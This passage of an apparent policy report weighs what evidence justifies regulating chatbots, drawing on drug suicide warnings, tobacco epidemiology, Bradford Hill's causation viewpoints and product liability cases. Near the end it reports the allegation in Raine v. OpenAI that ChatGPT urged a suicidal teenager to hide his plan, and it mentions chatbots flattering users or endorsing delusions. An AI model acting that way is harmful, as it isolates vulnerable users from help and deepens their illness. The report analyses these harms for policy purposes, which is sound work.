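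Most of the decline among veterans therefore came before the FDA imposed its strongest warning. This weakens the idea that governments can safely start with a light measure, because a preliminary announcement frightened more people away from the drug than the boxed warning did. But the announcement wasn't the only cause. Congress held a hearing in 2008 whose title called varenicline a "suicide-inducing drug", and the veterans' health service issued its own warnings and required doctors to assess suicide risk before prescribing it.

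Desai and colleagues estimate that 411,712 more veterans would have taken varenicline from 2009 to 2016 if use had stayed at its 2008 level. They assume that about 5% would have quit smoking as a result:

411,712 × 0.0499 ≈ 20,544 people

Desai and colleagues use this to estimate 454 deaths. The number is very uncertain. They counted patients afresh each quarter, so the 411,712 may include some people more than once, and they took the death rates from people outside the veterans' system. They also didn't estimate how many psychiatric crises the warnings may have prevented. A British study found no difference in deaths over two years between people who used varenicline and those who used nicotine replacement. Still, smoking kills so many people that even a small drop in successful attempts to quit would matter.

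The FDA's 2009 warning was reasonable given what it knew. Ordering a trial at the same time was even better, because without it the boxed warning might have stayed indefinitely. The weakness was the delay, since for seven years smokers and doctors saw a warning that made the drug look more dangerous than it was.

### Two other warnings about suicide

The FDA has also put suicide warnings on some drugs because of reports about other drugs. Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound are GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of drugs that reduce appetite. All three carried a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the day the FDA approved them for weight loss. The FDA based the warning on reports about various older weight-loss medicines (FDA, 2026). GLP-1 drugs for diabetes carried no such warning, even though some contain the same active ingredient.

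Reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs led the FDA to investigate in July 2023. Individual trials contained too few cases to give a precise answer, so the agency pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, depression or psychosis. It also compared 2,243,138 people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm among those who started a GLP-1 drug. In January 2026 it asked the companies to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts.

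The original warning grouped drugs by their use, but the risk may have depended on how the older drugs worked. Lawmakers could make the same mistake with chatbots. If they cover companion apps but not general assistants, they may regulate a language model in one product and not in another, even though the risk depends on whether the model flatters users or encourages their delusions.

The FDA could pool 91 trials only because companies had already run them, many to show that their drugs worked. In meeting the requirement to provide evidence of benefit, the companies also produced evidence about harm. Chatbot companies face no such requirement, and the few existing trials of chatbots are small and measure different things, so researchers would learn little about suicide by pooling them.

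The warning on antidepressants had better evidence from the start. In 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents, after pooling 24 short placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo, and no one in the trials died by suicide. Because patients were randomly assigned, this is much stronger evidence of causation than the reports about varenicline, but it covers thoughts and behaviour over a few months rather than deaths.

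The effects of the antidepressant warning are harder to judge. Desai and colleagues report that prescriptions for children and adolescents fell from 4.1 million in 2002–2003 to 2.8 million in 2006–2007, a drop of almost a third. They find this worrying because only 2% of young people who died by suicide were taking an antidepressant at the time. That figure suggests the drugs didn't cause most suicides, but it doesn't show that treatment would have saved the other 98%. Researchers still dispute whether the warning did more good than harm. It applied to the whole country at once, so they can't compare the outcomes with those of similar American teenagers whose doctors never heard about it.

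A warning can rest on good evidence of a risk and still do harm if it drives people away from a treatment they need. Legislators should ask what users will do after they read a warning about chatbots, since some may talk to a friend or a doctor instead, but others may talk to nobody.

### Where chatbots differ from drugs

General assistants and companion apps reach the public without anything like FDA approval. When the FDA warned about varenicline, it already had controlled trials showing that the drug helped people quit smoking. A legislator considering a warning about a companion app usually has no comparable evidence, and so can't judge whether a harm is serious "in proportion to" the benefit, as the FDA does for a boxed warning. It would be wrong to assume there is no benefit, because chatbots may have helped some of the patients in the Danish records. But it would be odd to let a company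 escape a duty because it had never measured whether its product helps anybody.

The FDA also writes most of its warnings on the assumption that a doctor will read them. The doctor can choose another drug, ask about past illness and check on the patient a week later. Nobody does this for chatbot users, so they would have to apply a warning or contraindication themselves, even though they may be manic or convinced that the chatbot is conscious. But a chatbot, unlike a pill, can respond to signs of distress during a conversation. Requirements for how the chatbot behaves are therefore a better substitute for the prescriber than a longer warning.

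Chatbots also change much faster than drugs. Varenicline was the same molecule in 2016 as in 2009, so the results of a seven-year trial still applied to it. If a chatbot trial took that long, its results would apply to a product that had disappeared years earlier.

Some regulatory mistakes also do less harm when the product can be changed. The FDA couldn't have Pfizer remove only the suspected psychiatric effects from varenicline, so it could protect people only by warning them or discouraging use. A chatbot company can change one kind of reply without changing the others. If a law stopped chatbots from encouraging patients to skip their antipsychotics, and regulators later learned that few patients had ever followed such advice, hardly anybody would have lost anything useful.

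## What evidence was enough to act on tobacco?

The FDA put a boxed warning on varenicline, a drug that helps people quit smoking, less than two years after first issuing a safety alert about it. Cigarettes carried no health warning in the US until 1966, more than 15 years after two large studies had linked them to lung cancer. This delay, which people who want early rules for AI often cite, is mainly an example of a government waiting after it had enough evidence. The evidence against cigarettes was much stronger than anything now available on chatbots.

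### From hospital patients to doctors

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Suspected causes included cigarettes, car exhaust, coal fires and dust from tarred roads. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported a *case-control study*, which starts with people who have a disease and compares their past exposure with that of people who don't. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients, mostly in London hospitals, and 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other diseases.

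Among the men, 2 of the 649 with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 without it. The odds of being a smoker were therefore much higher in the first group:

(647 / 2) / (622 / 27) ≈ 14

For a rare disease, this odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The estimate is very imprecise, with a rough confidence interval of 3 to 59, because nearly every man smoked and the comparison depends on just 29 non-smokers. The amounts people smoked were more informative. Among the male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked the equivalent of at least 25 cigarettes a day, against 13.5% of the others.

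Interviewers who expected to find heavy smoking might have pressed the cancer patients harder. Doll and Hill checked this by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. The smoking recorded for them matched that of the other patients without the disease. The cancer couldn't have caused the smoking either, since the patients had started smoking long before their symptoms began. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer, although they didn't know which substance was responsible and were puzzled that inhaling seemed to make no difference.

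Their design would suit studies of chatbots. Suppose heavy chatbot use multiplies the risk of a first psychotic episode by 1.5, and 10% of people without psychosis are heavy users. About 14% of new patients would then be heavy users. By the formula used earlier for cohort studies, researchers would need about 900 patients and 900 people without psychosis, however rare the illness is. Dated chat logs could replace patients' memories of past use. Confounding could still bias the results, and the researchers would have to exclude any heavy use that began after the first symptoms.

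Doll and Hill next turned to a cohort. In November 1951, 34,439 male British doctors reported their smoking habits, and researchers followed them for up to 50 years (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005, *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking*). The first results came out in 1954. Because the doctors had described their habits in advance, a later diagnosis couldn't distort their answers. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, gives these death rates from lung cancer:

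| Cigarettes a day | Deaths per 1,000 doctors a year | Relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 |

### How scientists accepted a cause without a trial

Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for 20 years. In 1962 the US Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, appointed ten physicians and scientists to judge the existing evidence. Klebe (1979), in *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*, reports that health organisations, federal agencies and the tobacco industry could each veto any candidate without giving a reason. Nobody who had already taken a public position could serve. These rules made it harder for the industry to dismiss the result as the work of campaigners.

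In January 1964, the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Its *Summaries and Conclusions* reports that seven cohort studies had followed 1,123,000 men, and that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. All but one of 29 case-control studies also linked smoking to lung cancer. Laboratory researchers had found seven cancer-causing compounds in tobacco smoke, and autopsies had shown abnormal cells in smokers' airways. The committee's *Criteria for Judgment* explains that statistics alone can't prove causation and that the final step is a matter of judgment.

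The size of the relative risk made that step much easier. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden factor, such as a gene, makes people both smoke and develop cancer. The factor multiplies the risk of cancer by k, and it is present in a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers. Smokers would then appear to have a relative risk of:

[1 + (k − 1)p₁] / [1 + (k − 1)p₀]

However large k is, the relative risk produced by the factor can't exceed p₁ / p₀, the ratio of its prevalence among smokers to its prevalence among non-smokers. To explain a relative risk of 10.8, the factor would have to be at least 10.8 times as common among smokers. If 60% of smokers had it, no more than 5.6% of non-smokers could. Hill argues that anything so closely tied to smoking should be easy to detect. A relative risk of 1.5 is much easier to explain by another factor, and for chatbots that factor could be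 loneliness.

Heart disease was a harder case and closer to the problem with chatbots. Smokers died of coronary artery disease at only 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, and the committee accepted that causation was "not proven". It nevertheless thought it "more prudent from the public health viewpoint" to assume that smoking was a cause than to wait until no uncertainty remained. This assumption mattered because coronary disease accounted for 45% of the excess deaths among smokers and lung cancer for only 16%. But the committee already had a strong case against cigarettes, and giving them up would reduce both risks, so it never had to decide whether a relative risk of 1.7 would justify action by itself.

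### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

In 1965 Hill set out nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal:

1. strength: how much more common the disease is among exposed people;
2. consistency: whether different researchers, places and methods give the same answer;
3. specificity: whether the exposure goes with particular diseases and not with every kind of illness;
4. temporality: whether the exposure came first;
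5. biological gradient, or dose-response: whether more exposure goes with more disease;
6. plausibility: whether there is a believable biological mechanism;
7. coherence: whether causation fits the other known facts about the disease;
8. experiment: whether the disease becomes less common when people reduce the exposure;
9. analogy: whether something similar already causes similar harm.

Hill called these "viewpoints" and denied that they were rules. They all help to judge whether any other explanation is at least as likely as cause and effect. Hill did not require a known mechanism. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners of a Welsh nickel refinery, 16 died of lung cancer in ten years, when one death was expected from national rates. Hill considered the hazard proved, although nobody had identified the substance responsible. The main weakness in the case against chatbots is therefore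 the lack of an expected number of psychotic episodes or suicides to compare with the cases, not the unconfirmed feedback loop.

Without that number, nobody can judge the *strength* of the association. The best substitute is the comparison of Replika users' posts with other people's, but a bereavement or break-up could explain the difference.

*Temporality* was easy to establish for smoking, which began decades before the cancer. With chatbots, illness or loneliness sometimes came first. Dated chat logs could establish the order in individual cases, but they can't show whether the early stages of an illness had already changed how somebody used the chatbot.

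Smokers and chatbot users both choose their own dose, but a *dose-response* pattern is stronger evidence of harm for smoking because reverse causation is easier to rule out. A cancer that appears in 1960 can't have made a doctor smoke 30 cigarettes a day in 1951, while loneliness can make somebody chat for three hours that same evening. The trial that blocked people's access to AI is also evidence against a simple dose-response effect on loneliness.

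Hill thought *experiment* could provide the strongest support. For smoking, the best available evidence came from people who had quit. Former smokers had a death rate about 40% above that of non-smokers, compared with 70% for current smokers. Chatbots are easier to study by experiment, because researchers can randomly assign a feature and measure some of its effects within weeks. But the trials so far have been too small to test for psychosis or suicide.

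Hill's example of *analogy* was thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. He thought doctors would then be right to accept slighter evidence against another drug in pregnancy. Few people would ask for a cohort study before telling a crisis-line volunteer to stop agreeing with callers' delusions, which is a reasonable argument for holding chatbots to a similar standard. But it is easy to choose an analogy that gives the desired answer, and an opponent of regulation could compare companion chatbots with romantic novels.

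### Different evidence for different actions

Hill insisted that scientists should judge causation without considering what action might follow. But he thought the evidence needed to act should depend on the damage done if the suspicion is wrong. Slight evidence was enough to act against the morning-sickness drug, and fair evidence might justify replacing a machine oil that probably causes cancer with one that doesn't. Making people give up cigarettes needed very strong evidence, though even that need not satisfy every critic.

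This principle is sensible, but Hill applies it too casually to morning sickness. He writes that "the good lady" will doubtless survive without the drug, but severe sickness in pregnancy can put a woman in hospital. A decision to restrict also needs evidence about the harm it would do if mistaken, as the decline in varenicline prescriptions showed.

Hill's machine oil example is the most useful one for chatbots, because a company can likewise replace a dangerous reply with a safer one. Taking companion chatbots away from adults who like them is closer to making people give up cigarettes.

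By Hill's standard, a warning on cigarette packs needed only slight or fair evidence, because smokers could ignore the warning. The 1950 studies provided enough evidence to justify one.

### What Congress required

| US legislation | Year | Years after the 1950 studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packs must say that smoking "may be hazardous" | 1965 | 15 |
| Packs must call smoking "dangerous"; cigarette advertising on television and radio becomes illegal | 1970 | 20 |
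| Labels must say that smoking causes lung cancer | 1984 | 34 |
| The FDA gains authority over tobacco products | 2009 | 59 |

Ignorance of the harm doesn't explain the delay in acting on tobacco. Klebe describes a scientific group that reviewed 16 studies from five countries and concluded that heavy smoking causes lung cancer. The Surgeon General publicly agreed in 1957, seven years before the well-known report on smoking and health.

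Within a week of the 1964 report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, moved to require warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. The Schaffer Library of Drug Policy quotes proposed wording that cigarettes "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". The historian Sarah Milov says in a History.com article by Friedman that the industry preferred to deal with Congress because it expected lawmakers to protect its interests. The FTC delayed the requirement after a House committee asked it to wait.

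Congress then passed the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965), which required cigarette packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The maximum fine was $10,000. The law also prohibited any other mandatory health statement on packs and, until July 1969, prevented regulators from requiring a warning in advertisements. One of its declared purposes was to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules.

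The weak label therefore blocked stronger ones. When the FTC again proposed a warning in advertisements in 1969, Congress strengthened the label on packs but delayed the FTC for another two years. It also stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) explains. A chatbot law could also block stronger rules if it required a brief reminder that the user is talking to software and barred states from requiring more. Legislators who accept a light duty because the evidence is incomplete should make sure they can strengthen it later.

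Public opinion changed faster than the law. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* cites surveys in which the share of Americans who believed smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. The enormous publicity around the 1964 report contributed to this rise. The label may have too, but nobody can separate their effects.

### Doubt as a strategy

The industry's own documents show that it used scientific uncertainty deliberately. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo. In 1972 an official at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described a strategy that had served the industry for nearly 20 years, which involved "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and presenting further research as the only way to settle the question. A company could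 keep calling for more research indefinitely, since more is always possible.

A company can mislead people without faking any results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but the research drew attention away from cigarettes. Companies can also fund scientists who already favour their position, or publish only the results they like.

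They can also demand stronger evidence of harm than of benefit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, counted a benefit to well-being as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect.) In a later collaboration between Meta and academics, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. The correction was defensible, but 0.076 would have counted as significant by the standard Meta had used for benefits.

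These examples come from social media and don't show that chatbot companies have hidden evidence of harm. OpenAI published its own estimates of distress among users and worked with MIT on a trial that reported some unfavourable results. But outsiders can't check the estimates without OpenAI's data.

Chatbot companies also control more of the important evidence than tobacco companies did. Doll and Hill could measure exposure by asking patients how much they smoked. Patients can estimate how many hours they spent with a chatbot, but an accurate record of its replies and of which model wrote them is usually on a company's servers.

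Asking for better evidence can be legitimate, though it is sometimes a delaying tactic. The large trial of varenicline was worth demanding, and it led the FDA to remove a warning. A reasonable test of a company's request for proof is whether it will let independent researchers use the data that could provide it. If it won't, legislators shouldn't count the missing evidence in its favour.

### Where the comparison fails

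Tobacco is a good precedent for requiring companies to share data, but a poor one for heavy restrictions on chatbots. Smokers were so much more likely than nonsmokers to get lung cancer that researchers could rule out most other explanations. Researchers have no comparable result for chatbots.

Cigarettes also changed slowly. Manufacturers added filters and reduced tar, but a doctor smoking in 1964 was using much the same kind of product as one smoking in 1951. Long-term studies of cigarettes therefore stayed relevant, but long-term studies of chatbots may not. However, a chatbot company can change what its product does, whereas no cigarette maker could remove the cancer risk from smoke.

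Tobacco and chatbots also differ in their benefits, though less obviously than people tend to assume. The 1964 committee thought smoking had "significant beneficial effects", mainly on mental health, but had no way to measure them and declined to weigh them against the harms. Lawmakers are in a similar position with companion chatbots, though not with chatbots built to treat depression, whose benefits researchers have measured in trials.

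The harms also develop at different speeds. Lung cancer appeared 20 to 50 years after people began to smoke, so a government that restricted cigarettes in 1950 would have waited decades to see the full effect. In the published chatbot cases, people became ill within days or months. If a rule about chatbots prevents psychiatric emergencies, hospital records could start to show it within a year or two, provided someone counted the emergencies before the rule began.

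## What proof of causation do product liability courts require?

A court hearing a product liability claim can normally order a company to pay damages, which is a binding obligation, only if the product was more likely than not a cause of the claimant's injury. Congress, by contrast, could require a warning on cigarettes without deciding whether smoking had killed any particular person. The existing studies can't show that a chatbot was more likely than not a cause of a particular person's suicide or psychosis. Even so, Character.AI has settled with several families, and a jury has held two social media companies liable for a young woman's addiction while the science was still in dispute.

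### What a claimant has to prove

US product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary. In a *design defect* claim, the injured person usually argues that the company could have made the product safer at a reasonable cost. This may be fairly easy to show for chatbots, because chatbots available at the same time differed greatly in the tests with simulated patients. In a *failure to warn* claim, the injured person argues that the company knew or should have known about a danger and didn't adequately warn users. Claimants often also allege *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care.

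The claimant must show that the particular failing caused the injury. For a design defect, this means showing that a safer design would probably have prevented the harm. For a missing warning, it means showing that the user would probably have heeded one, which is hard to argue if the user was manic at the time, though some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning. A negligence claim also requires that the company could have foreseen the danger. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI is contesting this point in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

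Civil courts in the US and Britain decide facts on the *balance of probabilities*, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. A claimant wins if the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. The claimant has to meet that standard for both general and specific causation.

### Why courts look for a doubled risk

Suppose that 14 in every 100,000 non-users and 21 in every 100,000 users die by suicide in a year, and that chatbots cause the whole difference. Seven of the 21 users would otherwise have lived, but nobody can tell which seven. If a court knows nothing else about a user who died, the probability that the chatbot caused the death is 7/21, or one in three.

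The same reasoning works for any relative risk (RR). If the rate among non-users is r, the rate among users is RR × r, and the excess is RR × r − r. The share of cases among users that the exposure caused is therefore:

(RR × r − r) / (RR × r) = (RR − 1) / RR

| Relative risk | Share of exposed cases due to the exposure |
| --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 1.7 (heart disease in smokers, 1964 report) | 41% |
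| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10.8 (lung cancer in smokers, 1964 report) | 91% |

The share of cases among exposed people that are attributable to the exposure passes 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. Some US courts have therefore required a doubled risk when a claimant relies on epidemiology alone, while others treat it as one piece of evidence among several.

Under a strict version of this rule, smokers with lung cancer would win and smokers with heart disease would lose, although heart disease accounted for far more of the excess deaths among smokers. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among a billion users by half, they would cause about 45,000 deaths a year, but no family could win on the statistics alone. If the relative risk were 2.1, every family could win, including the 48% whose relative would have died anyway. The rule is for settling individual claims, and a legislature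 has no reason to adopt it as the threshold for regulating a product that millions of people use.

The formula can also mislead about an individual because a relative risk is an average. The relative risk could be 1.5 overall but 4 among people who chat for hours every night, and for one of them the share would be 75%. Confounding can instead make the formula overstate the share. In the earlier example, where loneliness alone produced a relative risk of 1.57, the formula would attribute 36% of the deaths to chatbots when they had caused none.

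The formula is particularly unreliable when a product helps some people and harms others. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people would die by suicide without a chatbot. The chatbot saves 12 of them but causes the deaths of 12 people who would have lived. The rate is still 20, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, yet the chatbot caused 60% of the deaths. The formula also misses cases in which a product brings an illness forward. If a chatbot triggers psychosis at age 20 in someone who would otherwise have developed it at 30, a study that counts cases up to age 40 will find no difference.

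### What chat logs add to the statistics

Courts don't have to rely on statistics alone, and a chat log can change the probability a great deal. With a relative risk of 1.5, the odds that the chatbot caused a given death start at 1 to 2. Suppose that the log contains replies discouraging the user from telling anyone, and that such replies are four times as common in deaths that chatbots cause as in other deaths. The odds become:

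(1 / 2) × 4 = 2, or 2 to 1

That is a probability of 67%, which is enough to win. A log can also reduce the odds, for example if it shows that the user had a settled plan before opening the app and that the chatbot kept urging them to get help. The weakness of this calculation is that I made up the number 4. To estimate it, researchers would need logs from suicidal users who died and from similar users who didn't.

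Logs may be useful even when general causation is unsettled, because courts have long accepted that one person's words can lead another to act. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter after she told her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. Her messages were central to the case, and the conviction did not require a cohort study of the effects of text messages. The case suggests that a court could accept general causation fairly readily where a chatbot encouraged a suicide or helped someone plan it, although a criminal conviction of a person is not a precedent for product liability.

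The same argument is much weaker for psychosis, because it is common knowledge that people can be talked into things, but not that conversation can cause a psychotic illness in a healthy person. A log can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, but a claimant would still need an expert to explain why the delusion wouldn't have developed anyway.

### How judges screen expert evidence

US judges decide which experts a jury may hear. The federal standard comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's reasoning is reliable. They may ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether specialists generally accept it. A claimant whose only causation expert fails this screening will usually lose before trial.

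California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, has a similar test, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025). Judge Carolyn Kuhl applied it to the social media litigation in September 2025 and let 10 of the claimants' 11 experts testify. Her ruling, Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), compares two earlier decisions that give some idea of how a chatbot case might go.

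In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. His expert estimated that the exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, but no study had linked diesel exhaust to this particular lymphoma. The trial judge excluded the expert. The appeal court reversed, holding that experts don't need a study that states their conclusion, and that the first victims of a new toxic product "should not be barred from having their day in court". About 2% of American men develop this kind of lymphoma anyway. Even if all the extra cancers were lymphomas, the relative risk would be at most about 1.2, so the court evidently didn't require a doubled risk before a jury could hear the expert.

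In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), the courts excluded the opinion of an expert who relied on a single randomised trial, in which more people taking the diabetes drug saxagliptin were hospitalised for heart failure. The researchers who ran the trial had warned that the result might be a false positive, and the expert didn't consider other studies in people that had found no such link. But the FDA had added a heart failure warning to the drug's label in 2016, largely because of the same trial.

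An expert would repeat the Onglyza mistake by telling a jury about the 28 patients at Vanderbilt but leaving out the trials in which warm or flattering chatbots had no measurable effect on emotional health. One who weighed all of this evidence and still concluded that chatbots can worsen an existing psychosis would have a good chance of being allowed to testify in California. The plaintiff could still lose, because the judge checks only whether the expert's reasoning is sound enough for a jury to consider.

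The Supreme Court has also rejected the idea that evidence counts only if it is statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of Zicam, a cold remedy, for failing to disclose reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports couldn't matter to investors because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, noting that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. But it added that the mere existence of such reports isn't enough, because their source, content and context also matter.

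*Matrixx* concerned what a company must tell its investors. It did not lower the standard of proof for causation, though people sometimes cite it as if it had, and the Court expressly declined to define reliable evidence of causation. For chatbots, its most direct lesson is that a company can't withhold a worrying set of incident reports from investors just because nobody has run a large study.

### Lawsuits that moved ahead of the science

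Daubert concerned Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug of the kind Bradford Hill was willing to restrict on slight evidence. Families blamed it for their children's missing or shortened limbs. By the time of the Supreme Court's decision, more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients had failed to show that it caused birth defects. The families' experts relied on animal and laboratory studies, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of others' data. When the case went back to the appeal court in 1995, the judges required evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk, and the families lost.

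The manufacturer won most of the roughly 2,000 claims, and an appeal court overturned a jury's 1987 award of $95 million to one family. But the company had stopped selling the drug in 1983, blaming the cost of litigation. Birth defects, which the drug almost certainly didn't cause, did not become rarer afterwards, while hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose. American women had no approved drug for morning sickness for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name in 2013.

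Silicone breast implants are a more complicated example. In the early 1990s, juries awarded millions of dollars to women who said implants had given them diseases of the immune system. The FDA restricted them in 1992 because the manufacturers hadn't shown the implants were safe. In 1994 the companies agreed to settle for more than $4 billion, and a year later the largest manufacturer, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy.

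Good studies came out only after most of this had happened. In 1994, Mayo Clinic researchers reported that 5 of 749 women with implants had developed a connective tissue disease, compared with 10 of 1,498 without them, the same rate. The study was small, and its confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.34 to 2.97, so it couldn't rule out a doubled risk. In 1996, a survey of nearly 400,000 health professionals found a relative risk of 1.24. Even if implants caused all of that increase, they would account for only about 19% of the cases among women who had them. The US Institute of Medicine concluded in 1999 that there was no convincing evidence that implants caused such diseases, and the FDA allowed them back on the general market in 2006.

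Implants turned out to cause a different disease. Dutch researchers found in 2018 that 32 of 43 women with a rare lymphoma in the breast had implants, compared with 1 of 146 women with other breast lymphomas. The odds ratio is:

(32 / 11) / (1 / 145) ≈ 422

Under the relative risk formula, more than 99% of cases among women with implants would be due to the implants. The courts had spent years examining the wrong illness, and a null result for one kind of harm is weak evidence about others.

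### What courts have decided so far

By early December 2026, only one of the main cases had produced a finding on causation, and it was about social media.

| Case | Status | Finding on causation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | $6 million verdict; Meta has appealed | The companies' designs were a substantial factor in the harm |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settled | None |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | No verdict reported | None reported |
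| Nine states' suits against OpenAI | Filed in June and October 2026 | None reported |

#### The social media verdict

A young woman known as K.G.M. said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube at an early age and developed depression and anxiety as a result. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. Half of the $6 million verdict was punitive damages, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, and Meta has to pay 70% of the total. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had reached a verdict that Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) calls historic.

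In California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, which means that it contributed more than trivially. K.G.M. therefore didn't have to prove that the apps were the only cause. In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features had caused the harm regardless of what content K.G.M. had seen. At that stage, a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

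The companies say there is no scientific consensus that social media causes addiction and no recognised diagnosis of it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress*. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) makes a similar objection. These objections are a good reason not to cite the verdict as evidence that social media is addictive in general, but they weaken the verdict itself less, because the jury heard evidence about one woman's life. Other claimants may find specific causation harder to prove. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Kuhl allowed evidence of other possible causes, such as sexual assault.

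#### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims go ahead. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, notes that this decision treated an entire chatbot as a product. Conway also said she wasn't yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech, a question that also affects chatbot laws. But judges have to assume at this stage that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused any harm. The company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in January 2026, before any court had ruled on causation in them.

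Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT guided him towards it. According to their complaint, he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning, and the chatbot urged him to keep it hidden. If a jury accepts that account, the chatbot's reply is unusually strong evidence of specific causation, because it may have removed a chance of rescue. OpenAI responds that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides rely on the same conversations, so a court needs the complete log and not just the worst excerpts.

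The state attorneys general avoid much of this difficulty because their suits are mainly about what OpenAI told the public about safety. Under most consumer protection laws, a state can win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death. Product tests and internal documents could be enough evidence. Such a case could therefore produce a binding order years before anyone settles whether chatbots cause psychosis. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight suits of October 2026 share the same lawyers, and that Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. California has combined many of the private suits against OpenAI into one proceeding.

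#### The Character.AI bankruptcy

*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms that Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

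The service hasn't shut down. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says a buyer called Smirks and Pangs has bid more than $32 million for the platform, while Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and certain other assets. Under-18s' accounts would not transfer. The court still has to approve both deals at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

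The company is asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, families with unresolved claims would generally have to seek payment from the old company's insurers or from what is left of the company, while the chatbot kept running under a new owner. Liability is a weak deterrent for a start-up that can go bankrupt before a case reaches trial.

### What changes in Europe

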